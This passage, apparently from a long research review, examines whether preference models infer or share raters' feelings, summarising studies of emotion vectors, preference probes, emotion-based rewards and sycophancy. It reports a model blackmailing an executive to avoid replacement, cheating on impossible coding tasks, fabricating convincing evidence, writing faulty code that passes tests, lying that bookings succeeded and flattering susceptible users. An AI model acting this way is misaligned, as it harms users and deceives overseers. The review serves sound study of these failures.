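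Removing the first direction should destroy the model's ranking if the model infers raters' feelings, and removing the second should destroy it if the model shares them. Removing the second would also disable a model that matches phrases, so the test set would need kind replies without stock phrases and replies that use stock phrases but don't comfort anyone. The researcher would probably have to intervene in the middle layers, where language models tend to represent emotion most clearly. The simple formula for the change in score does not apply there, because later layers process the altered activations further.

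### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers have studied assistants much more closely. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. Each story had to convey the emotion without naming it.

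They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left a vector for what was distinctive about that emotion. Finally, they removed the directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral conversations.

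The vectors responded to meaning as well as words. When a user reported taking Tylenol for pain, changing only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active. The main axis of variation among the vectors corresponded to valence and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors were related to the model's choices by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and follow the Bradley–Terry rule on a different scale. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more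 strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

Those correlations show only that the information is present. The researchers therefore added vectors to the activations for half the activities and had the model choose again. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated more strongly with preference also tended to have larger effects (r = 0.85).

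The correlations were similar in almost every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. Most layers therefore contained information that did little to determine the choice.

The push was also large, at half the typical size of the activations. At that strength, the model no longer seemed to recognise some activities. When asked to describe defrauding the elderly while "blissful" was active, it wrote about making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in ratings may therefore have come from the model misreading the activity rather than evaluating it differently.

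Much weaker steering changed other behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of trials without steering, in 72% when the researchers added "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, and never when they added "calm" at that strength. Adding "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of emotion in its text. Researchers who examine only what a model writes could miss such an influence.

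These results support the claim that the model represents feelings, and show that the representations affect what it does. But they do not show that the model shares anyone's response, because the activities involved no rater or user whose feelings it could match.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, a language model has to keep track of at least two speakers' emotions. To examine how Claude does this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, assigning each speaker an emotion at random. They extracted one set of vectors for each speaker's emotions from that speaker's own turns and another set from the other speaker's turns.

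The model represented the current speaker's anger with very similar vectors whether the speaker was the human or the Assistant. The vectors for the other speaker's anger were also similar in both cases. The directions for the current speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles), so moving along one changes the position along the other very little. The model can therefore represent a furious user and a calm Assistant at the same time.

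The vectors for the present speaker's emotions and those for the other speaker's emotions were arranged in very similar ways. In both sets, anger lies near hostility and far from calm. The researchers found this similarity by comparing all 171 emotions with one another within each set.

Neither set of vectors was specific to the Assistant. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced almost the same vectors. The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker from the other participant, and the Assistant alternates between these roles. Sofroniew and colleagues could not rule out a separate representation of the Assistant's emotions that their methods missed. They also looked for a signal that tracked a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when it was irrelevant to the current text, but found nothing convincing.

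This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model represents what different people feel. It also makes sharing harder to identify, because the present speaker's vectors represent the user's emotion while the user is speaking, and those vectors seem the natural place to look for a response of the model's own.

The right angle between the sets also counts against the simplest version of Millidge's spillover argument. If a system learned to assign negative value to movement along the present speaker's pain direction, it would assign a value close to zero to another person's pain, because that pain's direction is at right angles to the speaker's. Later layers could still combine the two directions, so this does not rule out spillover.

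Steering with the other speaker's emotions produced something closer to a reaction than a match. The researchers gave the model the message "Hi, Claude." and added a vector for the other speaker's emotion. With "afraid", the model offered reassurance, and with "angry", it apologised. The geometry shows a similar pattern:

| Other speaker's emotion | Most similar emotions of the present speaker |
|---|---|
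| Angry | Sorry, guilty, docile |
| Afraid | Valiant, paranoid, vigilant |
| Proud | Amazed, surprised, thankful |
| Loving | Grief-stricken, heartbroken, overwhelmed |
| Nervous | Impatient, grumpy, irritated |

The pleasantness of one speaker's emotions had a correlation of only 0.07 with the pleasantness of the other's, which is evidence against the model mainly mirroring people's feelings. Arousal, or how intense an emotion is, had a correlation of −0.47, so agitation in one speaker tended to go with calm in the other. "Afraid" was among the closest matches for another speaker's fear, which is some sign of contagion. All the similarities were modest, at 0.36 or less on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They may reflect how Claude writes dialogue, because Claude wrote the dialogues the researchers used.

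A reaction that differs from the user's feeling could still match what a rater feels. For example, a rater who reads an angry user's message may feel apologetic on the assistant's behalf. The study included no raters, so it could not test this.

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) traced the user's emotion from the prompt to the reply in a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. They used short descriptions of situations, such as the death of a parent, each labelled with one of ten emotions. A probe on the model's 11th layer identified the right emotion 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 54.6%, so word frequencies account for most of the probe's success.

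The model then wrote 200 short replies in the role of a medical assistant. Average alignment with the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the user's message to 0.125 in the reply. It fell most for "furious" and "angry", but rose slightly when users were grateful.

Bollepally and colleagues treat alignment in the reply as a form of affective empathy. But a good reply to a furious person is not usually furious, so lower alignment may be appropriate. They measured alignment by running the finished reply through the model as plain text, which captures the reply's tone and not a state that produced it. Since they did not intervene on the activations, the results do not show whether the representation of the user's emotion affected the reply. The study gives modest support for the claim that the model represents users' feelings, but little evidence about whether it shares them.

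### A direction for preference

An evaluative state has to favour or count against something, but a model can represent an emotion without doing either. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an evaluative state in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had language models choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each task. They then trained a probe to predict these values from the model's activations as it read a task.

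In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the values of tasks it had not seen, and at 0.83 for tasks on a topic missing from its training. A probe trained on a separate network that encodes only the content of a text did worse. The activations therefore seem to contain more information about the model's preferences than a description of the task does.

The researchers had trained the probe on the model's default persona, the helpful Assistant, and then prompted the model to adopt other personas, including an evil one. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, even though those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. A probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have produced a negative correlation. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but its positive sign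 suggests that the two personas partly share a way of representing what they favour.

A more direct test compared responses that carried out harmful tasks with responses that carried out harmless versions of the same tasks. The probe scored the harmful responses an average of 4.52 points lower with the Assistant persona and 1.15 points higher with the evil persona. The probe on the separate text-encoding network scored them lower with both personas.

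Steering had a much stronger effect than one might expect from these correlations. Gilg and colleagues added the preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical activation size, the chance that Gemma chose the task they added it to rose from about 1% to 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering with the same direction also moved the choices of six other personas from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering worked best at an earlier layer than the one where the probe generalised best.

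So the model has an internal evaluation that drives its choices, which is one of the two things sharing requires. The study did not test the other, a match with a rater's response. It is also unclear whose evaluation this is. Telling the model "you adore cheese" raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and the model's choices changed accordingly. The direction may represent what the current character would like, with the network predicting this through the same processes it uses to make its own choices, as simulation theory proposes people do when they predict others. A preference model built on Gemma might use the direction to evaluate replies itself, to estimate what a rater would favour, or not at all.

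### Hidden valence

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a pleasant or unpleasant internal state could affect a later choice without leaving a trace in the text. They made a valence direction from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. A language model then visited each of two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times and described its experience there. They steered the model along the valence direction in only one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

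More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. This may have been because steering also made the descriptions more positive, and the model could read them when it chose. Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all the descriptions without steering. They then ran the same text through the model again, steering it only while it processed the passages about one zone. The words were now identical in every condition, and the only difference was in the cache, where a language model stores intermediate results from earlier text to use when producing later text.

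They measured the preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of naming the steered zone, S, and the unsteered zone, U:

$$m = \log p_S - \log p_U$$

The hidden effect is the change in m when the steered cache replaces an unsteered one. If the model were otherwise indifferent between the two zones and named one of them, a change of 1 would raise its chance of choosing S from 50% to 73%. Five of the seven models showed a robust effect with the expected sign, and random directions had much smaller effects. The two exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Gilg and colleagues controlled Gemma's choices almost completely, so a direction that drives a model's choices does not guarantee that the model will also act on valence left over from earlier text.

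The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit instead of the model's own, and the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone changed just as much. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model represents the valence as a property of the zone.

That result fits two accounts. The model may evaluate the zone and predict that other people would agree, or it may store a fact about the zone's appeal and use it to predict anyone's choice, including its own. Telling the model that the other person enjoys unpleasant places could help to distinguish these accounts. If its prediction for that person reversed but its own choice stayed the same, the prediction and the choice would at least be separable. The experiment supports an evaluative state that affects choices, but not one that matches a particular person's feelings.

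Berg and Kaiser compared successive versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The hidden effect was almost absent after the model had learned only to predict text, and still small after it had learned from example responses. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, so learning from comparisons may help to connect valence with choice. But the evidence comes from a single family of models, and direct preference optimisation involves no separate preference model. It is still unknown whether training a network only to score responses would create the same connection.

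## Training on signals of feeling instead of choices

Developers can train a network on signs of feeling, such as smiles, a changing pulse or brain activity, instead of looking for feelings in a network trained on choices. They can then compare a model trained on people's feelings with one trained on the same people's choices. If the two models turn out the same, the distinction between feelings and choices matters little in practice.

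The models should differ only where the signals conflict. Suppose a rater smiles at the condolences but chooses the checklist because the guidelines require practical help. A model trained on the choice learns to score the checklist higher than the condolences, and one trained on the smile learns the reverse. Rare, random conflicts would hardly matter, since Wu found that flipping 10% of labels at random barely reduced a preference model's accuracy. But if the conflicts always favoured the same kind of reply, training on more data would not make the models agree.

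A network trained to predict smiles instead of choices can still rely on stock phrases, so changing the label does not determine how the network produces its score either.

### Faces and pulses

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used facial expressions to improve a network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. Each drawing starts from a list of 128 numbers. While 28 people looked at 334 drawings, a webcam recorded their faces and software measured their amusement, contentment, concentration and sadness, relative to each person's average expression. One network learned to predict these reactions from the 128 numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers to improve the predicted reactions.

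The adjusted drawings, which came from training on facial reactions, made a new group of 76 people look significantly more amused and less sad. In a separate test, people also preferred the adjusted drawings, choosing them over the originals 2,843 times to 1,770 (62%).

However, Jaques and colleagues used ratings to decide which expressions to reward. In a pilot with seven people, quality ratings correlated with contentment at 0.58 and with concentration at −0.58, so the researchers rewarded contentment and penalised concentration. Without the ratings, they could not have known whether a furrowed brow meant dislike or interest. Faces were also sometimes misleading, as when people smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures or at their own face on the screen, or when one person smiled broadly at a scribble.

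McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the pulse instead. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse in the fingertip weakens. Four people each drove through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor recorded this. A network learned to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, and its prediction became part of the reward for a driving agent:

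$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{r}$$

Here r is the reward for the task, such as driving fast, and r̃ is the predicted pulse, which is higher when a driver would be calmer. The parameter λ sets the balance between them.

McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: keeping up speed, travelling far and reaching a goal. In all three, the agent learned faster from a mixture of the task and pulse rewards, for example with λ at 0.25, than from the task reward alone. The pulse gives early warning, because it weakened before a collision as well as afterwards. But a driver's tension shows only which situations to avoid, not where the driver wants to go, and with the pulse reward alone the agent hardly moved.

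McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network was measuring little more than the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced its predictions with a formula based on that distance, and the agent did worse. They think the network also picked up context, such as the danger of turning at speed. The test rules out only one formula, so the network may still have relied on other visual cues that happened to accompany the drivers' tension.

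The trained agent avoids situations that made the drivers tense, and this avoidance guides its choices. Under the functional definition of sharing, this is closer to sharing the drivers' response than predicting someone's verdict would be. But the match may be only partial, because McDuff and Kapoor treat the pulse as a sign of high arousal, which doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Excitement can also be highly arousing, so the agent might avoid things the drivers enjoyed. Likewise, a rater's pulse might change on reading the condolences because they were moving or irritating.

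### Brain activity during reading

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and robotics researchers have used these signals as a reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes using the brain's response to errors to help a robot arm learn to reach past obstacles. That response shows that a person noticed a mistake, which is different from how they felt about the result.

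*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used EEG to tune a language model. The data came from an existing study in which 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and labelled the positive sentence as preferred. They trained a decoder, built on Llama 3 8B, to give the preferred sentence a higher score. The decoder was trained with the same loss as an ordinary preference model, but it took the readers' EEG for each word as input along with the text.

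| Decoder's input | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The EEG contained useful information, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the words. Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's predictions on pairs it had not seen in training to tune GPT-2 Large, an older language model, by direct preference optimisation.

To compare EEG labels with ordinary feedback, the researchers made 506 pairs from 47 sentences that people had also rated on a five-point sentiment scale. They tuned one version of GPT-2 on labels from the EEG decoder, one on labels from people's ratings and one on labels from the text-only decoder. GPT-4o then judged which version wrote more positive reviews. The EEG version did about as well as the other two, or slightly better.

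This result is little evidence about whether a model learns different things from feelings than from choices, because all three sets of labels were estimates of which sentence was more positive. Nobody recorded whether the readers liked the sentences. A reader who enjoyed a witty attack on a bad film would still have been counted as preferring the more positive sentence. The readers were also trying to classify the sentences, so their brain activity may reflect that judgment more than any feeling. GPT-2 learned to write positive text. Given the opening of a negative review that asked whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something, it completed the question, answered "Absolutely!" and continued with praise.

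*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring people's own reactions. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. Using EEG from a two-second window that ended just before the press, the best decoder predicted the answer correctly 80.7% of the time. But the decoder was trained on the button presses, so it detected a verdict early instead of measuring a feeling independently. The researchers also excluded trials in which people changed their minds on a second look, where a feeling and a verdict might be most likely to differ.

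They used the image generator without training it. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator made another image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. The comparison was with the first image, not with images revised equally often without EEG, so extra attempts could explain much of the improvement.

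### A simulated user's emotions as the reward

Recording people's bodies is slow, and reinforcement learning needs many thousands of reactions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, therefore replaced the person with a simulated user. Training works as follows:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives a role with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise.
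2. The policy replies to the simulated user's opening message.
3. The simulated user works out how the reply made it feel, writes down its private thoughts, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers.
4. The conversation continues until the simulated user's emotional goal is met, its score falls to 0 or ten turns have passed.
5. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. A conversation that ends at 85 earns 0.85, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring conversations more likely.

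Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. It scored 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark, which also uses simulated users, up from 13.3 before training and close to the 82.4 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. A version trained with the same algorithm but without the reasoning step scored 61.7. Training had little effect on mathematics, where the best version's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

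DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users in both training and testing, so the benchmark shows mainly that the policy learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters. The gain was far smaller on EQ-Bench3, a different test of emotional intelligence that a language model scores out of 100. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 60.1 for the original Qwen and 61.8 for the released RLVER model.

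The developers of RLVER call its rewards "verifiable" because a researcher can trace each change in the score to the simulated user's stated reasoning. Being able to trace the score does not show that a person would have felt the same. The emotion score is one language model's prediction of a feeling, and the prediction depends on how developers design the character. Under the instructions for the simulated user in *EIBench* (2026), for example, a token gesture changes its anger or trust by 1 or 2 points, and a reply that really shifts its attitude changes them by 6 to 8.

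A simulated user's temperament can greatly affect training. When Wang and colleagues made RLVER's simulated users more demanding and reserved, the trained policy scored only 66.4 on the original benchmark. It scored 44.7 with demanding users, while the policy trained with easier users scored 59.6 with them. The researchers suggest that reserved users gave the policy too little feedback to learn from.

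### Scoring both sides of a conversation

PERM is a response to methods that judge empathy from one side only, such as the user's reaction in RLVER. It draws on a psychological account in which a supporter understands someone's feelings, expresses that understanding, and the other person then feels understood. The policy first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A language model, GPT-4o mini, scores them from three points of view:

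- **Supporter:** whether the analysis identifies what the user feels and why (resonation), and whether the reply conveys this warmly and naturally (expression).
- **Seeker:** whether the reply would make the user feel better (reception).
- **Bystander:** whether the reply is clear, accurate and free of flattery.

With each score converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} + \lambda\,(R_{\text{bys}}-1)$$

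The first term is a harmonic mean, so one low score pulls it down sharply. If resonation and expression are both 1 but reception is 0.25, the harmonic mean is 0.5, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. With λ set to 0.5, a bystander score of 0.8 then subtracts 0.1, leaving a reward of 0.4. This reward is graded, although Zhang and colleagues found in *Echo-N1* that all-or-nothing rewards were harder for a policy to exploit.

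Wang and colleagues compared PERM with training on a general-purpose preference model, and also removed each part of PERM in turn.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| General preference model | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |
| PERM without resonation | 62.3 |
| PERM without expression | 66.2 |
| PERM without reception | 65.6 |
| PERM without the bystander | 64.9 |

PERM beat the preference model by 4.3 points, but that is weak evidence for training on feelings. Reception is the only part of PERM that predicts how the user will feel, and removing it lowered the score by just 1 point. Removing resonation eliminated the whole advantage, so PERM seems to have worked mostly by rewarding an accurate analysis of the user. Removing the bystander made replies warmer but lowered their overall score, which suggests that training had begun to increase warmth at the expense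 of other qualities.

EQ-Bench3 also rewards qualities much like those PERM trains for. A blinded study with 68 people is a better check. They read pairs of replies and chose the one that better grasped the user's emotions and the one that better dealt with the situation. The paper's abstract reports a 70% preference for PERM, but the results varied. Against the preference model, PERM won this often:

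| Source of the scenarios | Grasping emotions | Dealing with the situation |
|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues, also used in training | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| EQ-Bench3 | 66.7% | 72.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. On everyday scenarios like those in training, participants saw no difference in how well the two models grasped emotions. PERM did better on EQ-Bench3's more complicated scenarios. But participants were judging replies to someone else's situation, so the study measured onlookers' approval, not whether PERM's replies would make the person in that situation feel better.

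### Comparing the signals directly

The decisive experiment would be to train one model on people's feelings about a set of replies and another on the same people's choices between those replies. No published study appears to have done this, but two come close.

For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had online workers question two chatbots side by side and choose the better reply, while a website tracked their mouse and, through a webcam, their gaze. The researchers trained a program to predict the choices from these movements, then tuned eight small language models on either the actual or the predicted choices from 695 comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 before and after tuning.

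| Source of the labels | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 0.11 |
| Choices predicted from the text | 0.12 |
| Choices predicted mainly from gaze | 0.11 |
| Choices predicted mainly from the mouse | 0.35 |
| Choices predicted from gaze and mouse | 0.19 |

Training on choices predicted from mouse data worked better than training on the raters' actual choices, but the training methods differed. The method for predicted choices could use the confidence level of each prediction, while the actual choices had no confidence levels. Chang and colleagues think this partly explains why the actual choices did so poorly. Adding gaze data raised prediction accuracy from 62.7% to 64.2%, but the tuned models improved less than with mouse data alone, so better approval prediction did not guarantee a better policy.

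Mouse movements, like reading and response times, mostly show where people spent their attention. None of these signals measures feeling, and the program learned what the mouse movements meant from people's choices.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison, but with simulated people. In RLVER's training scenarios, 24.6% of the characters are validation-seekers, who secretly hope the policy will tell them they are blameless. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture. They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

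Before training, Qwen told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left this percentage almost unchanged. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seeking users raised it by 3 to 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies. At the lower rate, it would reach about 50% if half the users in training were validation-seeking.

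To test the effect of the training signal, Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. The rating model received neither the user's hidden goal nor the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. The researchers tested the trained policies on posters who were at fault and had explicitly asked for honesty. Training with 50% validation-seekers instead of 0% raised endorsement by 17.4 points with the emotion score and by 13.1 points with the rating.

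Rewarding emotion therefore had a somewhat larger effect, but both rewards pushed the policy in the same direction. In this experiment, the choice of signal mattered less than which users were in the training pool, perhaps partly because the two signals were not independent. The rating model's input included the user's reactions in the conversation, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion scores. Both signals also came from the same family of language models. A human rater who saw only one reply, and not the user's reaction to it, might give a rating that differed more from the user's feelings.

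Even with emotion as the reward, the policy learned what pleased users on average rather than how to recognise what each one wanted, because users' opening messages during training gave only weak clues about who wanted validation. It distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but endorsed both groups more readily. Asking for honesty did almost nothing to prevent this. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the policy endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the untrained model did.

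## What happens when systems are optimised for approval

Training against a preference model makes high-scoring replies more common, including any that raters approve of for bad reasons. Suppose one reply in a thousand tells the bereaved woman that her landlord has to give her more time. It would relieve her, and a rater who knows nothing about tenancies might choose it, but it is false and could leave her without a home. A reply this rare hardly affects a preference model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but if it scores well, a policy trained against the model can learn to write it every time.

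Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies, shows how this happens. Suppose the score is the sum of a reply's correctness and its appeal, meaning everything else that raters reward. If the two vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations σ_c and σ_a, the chosen reply beats the average reply by

$$\text{correctness: } \frac{m_N\,\sigma_c^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{appeal: } \frac{m_N\,\sigma_a^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}}$$

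Here m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 2.07 for 32 draws. If σ_c is 1 and σ_a is 2, the best of 32 replies gains 0.9 in correctness and 3.7 in appeal. If the policy cannot vary how correct its replies are, perhaps because it lacks the necessary information, the whole gain is in appeal.

To learn what optimisation has separated, researchers have to show the high-scoring replies to people:

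| People's reaction to a high-scoring reply | What has separated |
|---|---|
| They reject it | Score and approval |
| They approve of it and enjoy it, but it is false or harms them | Approval and truth or welfare |
| They approve of it but don't like it | Approval and feeling |

Most research on sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, concerns the middle row. The false assurance about the landlord could get a high score from all three models in the grieving-user example. A phrase-matching model would reward its warm wording, and an inferring model would correctly estimate that the rater finds it comforting. A sharing model would respond to it as favourably as the rater did, unless it had more information about tenancies. People can sincerely enjoy flattery, so a model that shared their responses could respond favourably to it too. Only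 cases in the bottom row would count against sharing, and finding them requires measuring feelings separately from approval.

### Flattering answers and correct ones

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

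To test whether human feedback encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, compared a reply that agreed with the user's mistake to replies that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

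The 95% figure comes from an uneven comparison. The plain corrections gave no details, while another preference model had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer.

Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. A reply that agreed with someone else's mistake did not flatter them, so those who chose it were probably persuaded by it. Their choices show that raters can approve of a false reply, but provide little evidence about how much people enjoy being flattered.

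Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 replies made the model less likely to give in to a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake. Reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat a user's mistake and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training was not its only source.

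Sharma and colleagues also made a preference model less sycophantic without retraining it. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-N sampling with the altered input produced less sycophantic replies. As with a note about what the rater likes, the scores could have changed because the model inferred what the person wanted or because it responded to the wording of the request.

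Later work suggests that preference data reward flattery less uniformly than this history might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring validation is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or when disagreement would serve them better.

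### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could raise people's approval without making answers more correct. In one task, a language model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it using rewards from either a general preference model, based on users' comparisons of chatbots, or one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

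Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
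| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators devised. Evaluators seemed to try just as hard, since they used the full three minutes on answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

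The cause is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training setup had cut the stories short. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The preference models were not given the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

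Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general preference model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the score increased. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell during training. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full stories either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

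The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but leaves intact the finding that people, who did have the passage, approved more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retest the task-specific preference model. In the programming task, they found about a third of the problems had been cut short. The setup also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to check. The question-answering result fits the case in the formula where correctness cannot vary, so optimisation can improve only appeal.

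None of this separates approval from feeling. The evaluators were trying to identify correct answers, and nobody asked whether they enjoyed the wrong ones.

### Finding the users who are easily won over

A policy can also learn which users to flatter. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice.

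Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to encourage those users and advise the rest properly. It told them apart by descriptions of their character, such as "dependent on the chatbot" or "able to make their own decisions". This happened even when the susceptible users were not described as gullible. The policy scored about the same as the untrained model on standard tests of sycophancy.

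In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people seeking validation were hard to identify, and the policy became more agreeable towards everyone. A policy seems to learn to flatter selectively when the people who will reward flattery can be identified.

A policy can target users this way without any concern for them, as long as it has some way of distinguishing them. It resembles the card player who recognises an opponent's fear and uses it to win. It may not even represent feelings, because it could have relied on particular words in the descriptions. When the researchers had the trained policy reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written concern for a user is therefore poor evidence that the user's welfare determines the reply.

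Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. When a booking tool always failed, the policy learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The policy stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

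No real users took part, and the researchers' prompts determined what the susceptible users rewarded. The experiment shows what a policy can learn if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues also expect paid raters to be harder to exploit individually, because a policy usually has no information about which rater will judge its output, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Feedback from users is different because the person giving the rating has just been talking to the system.

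### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

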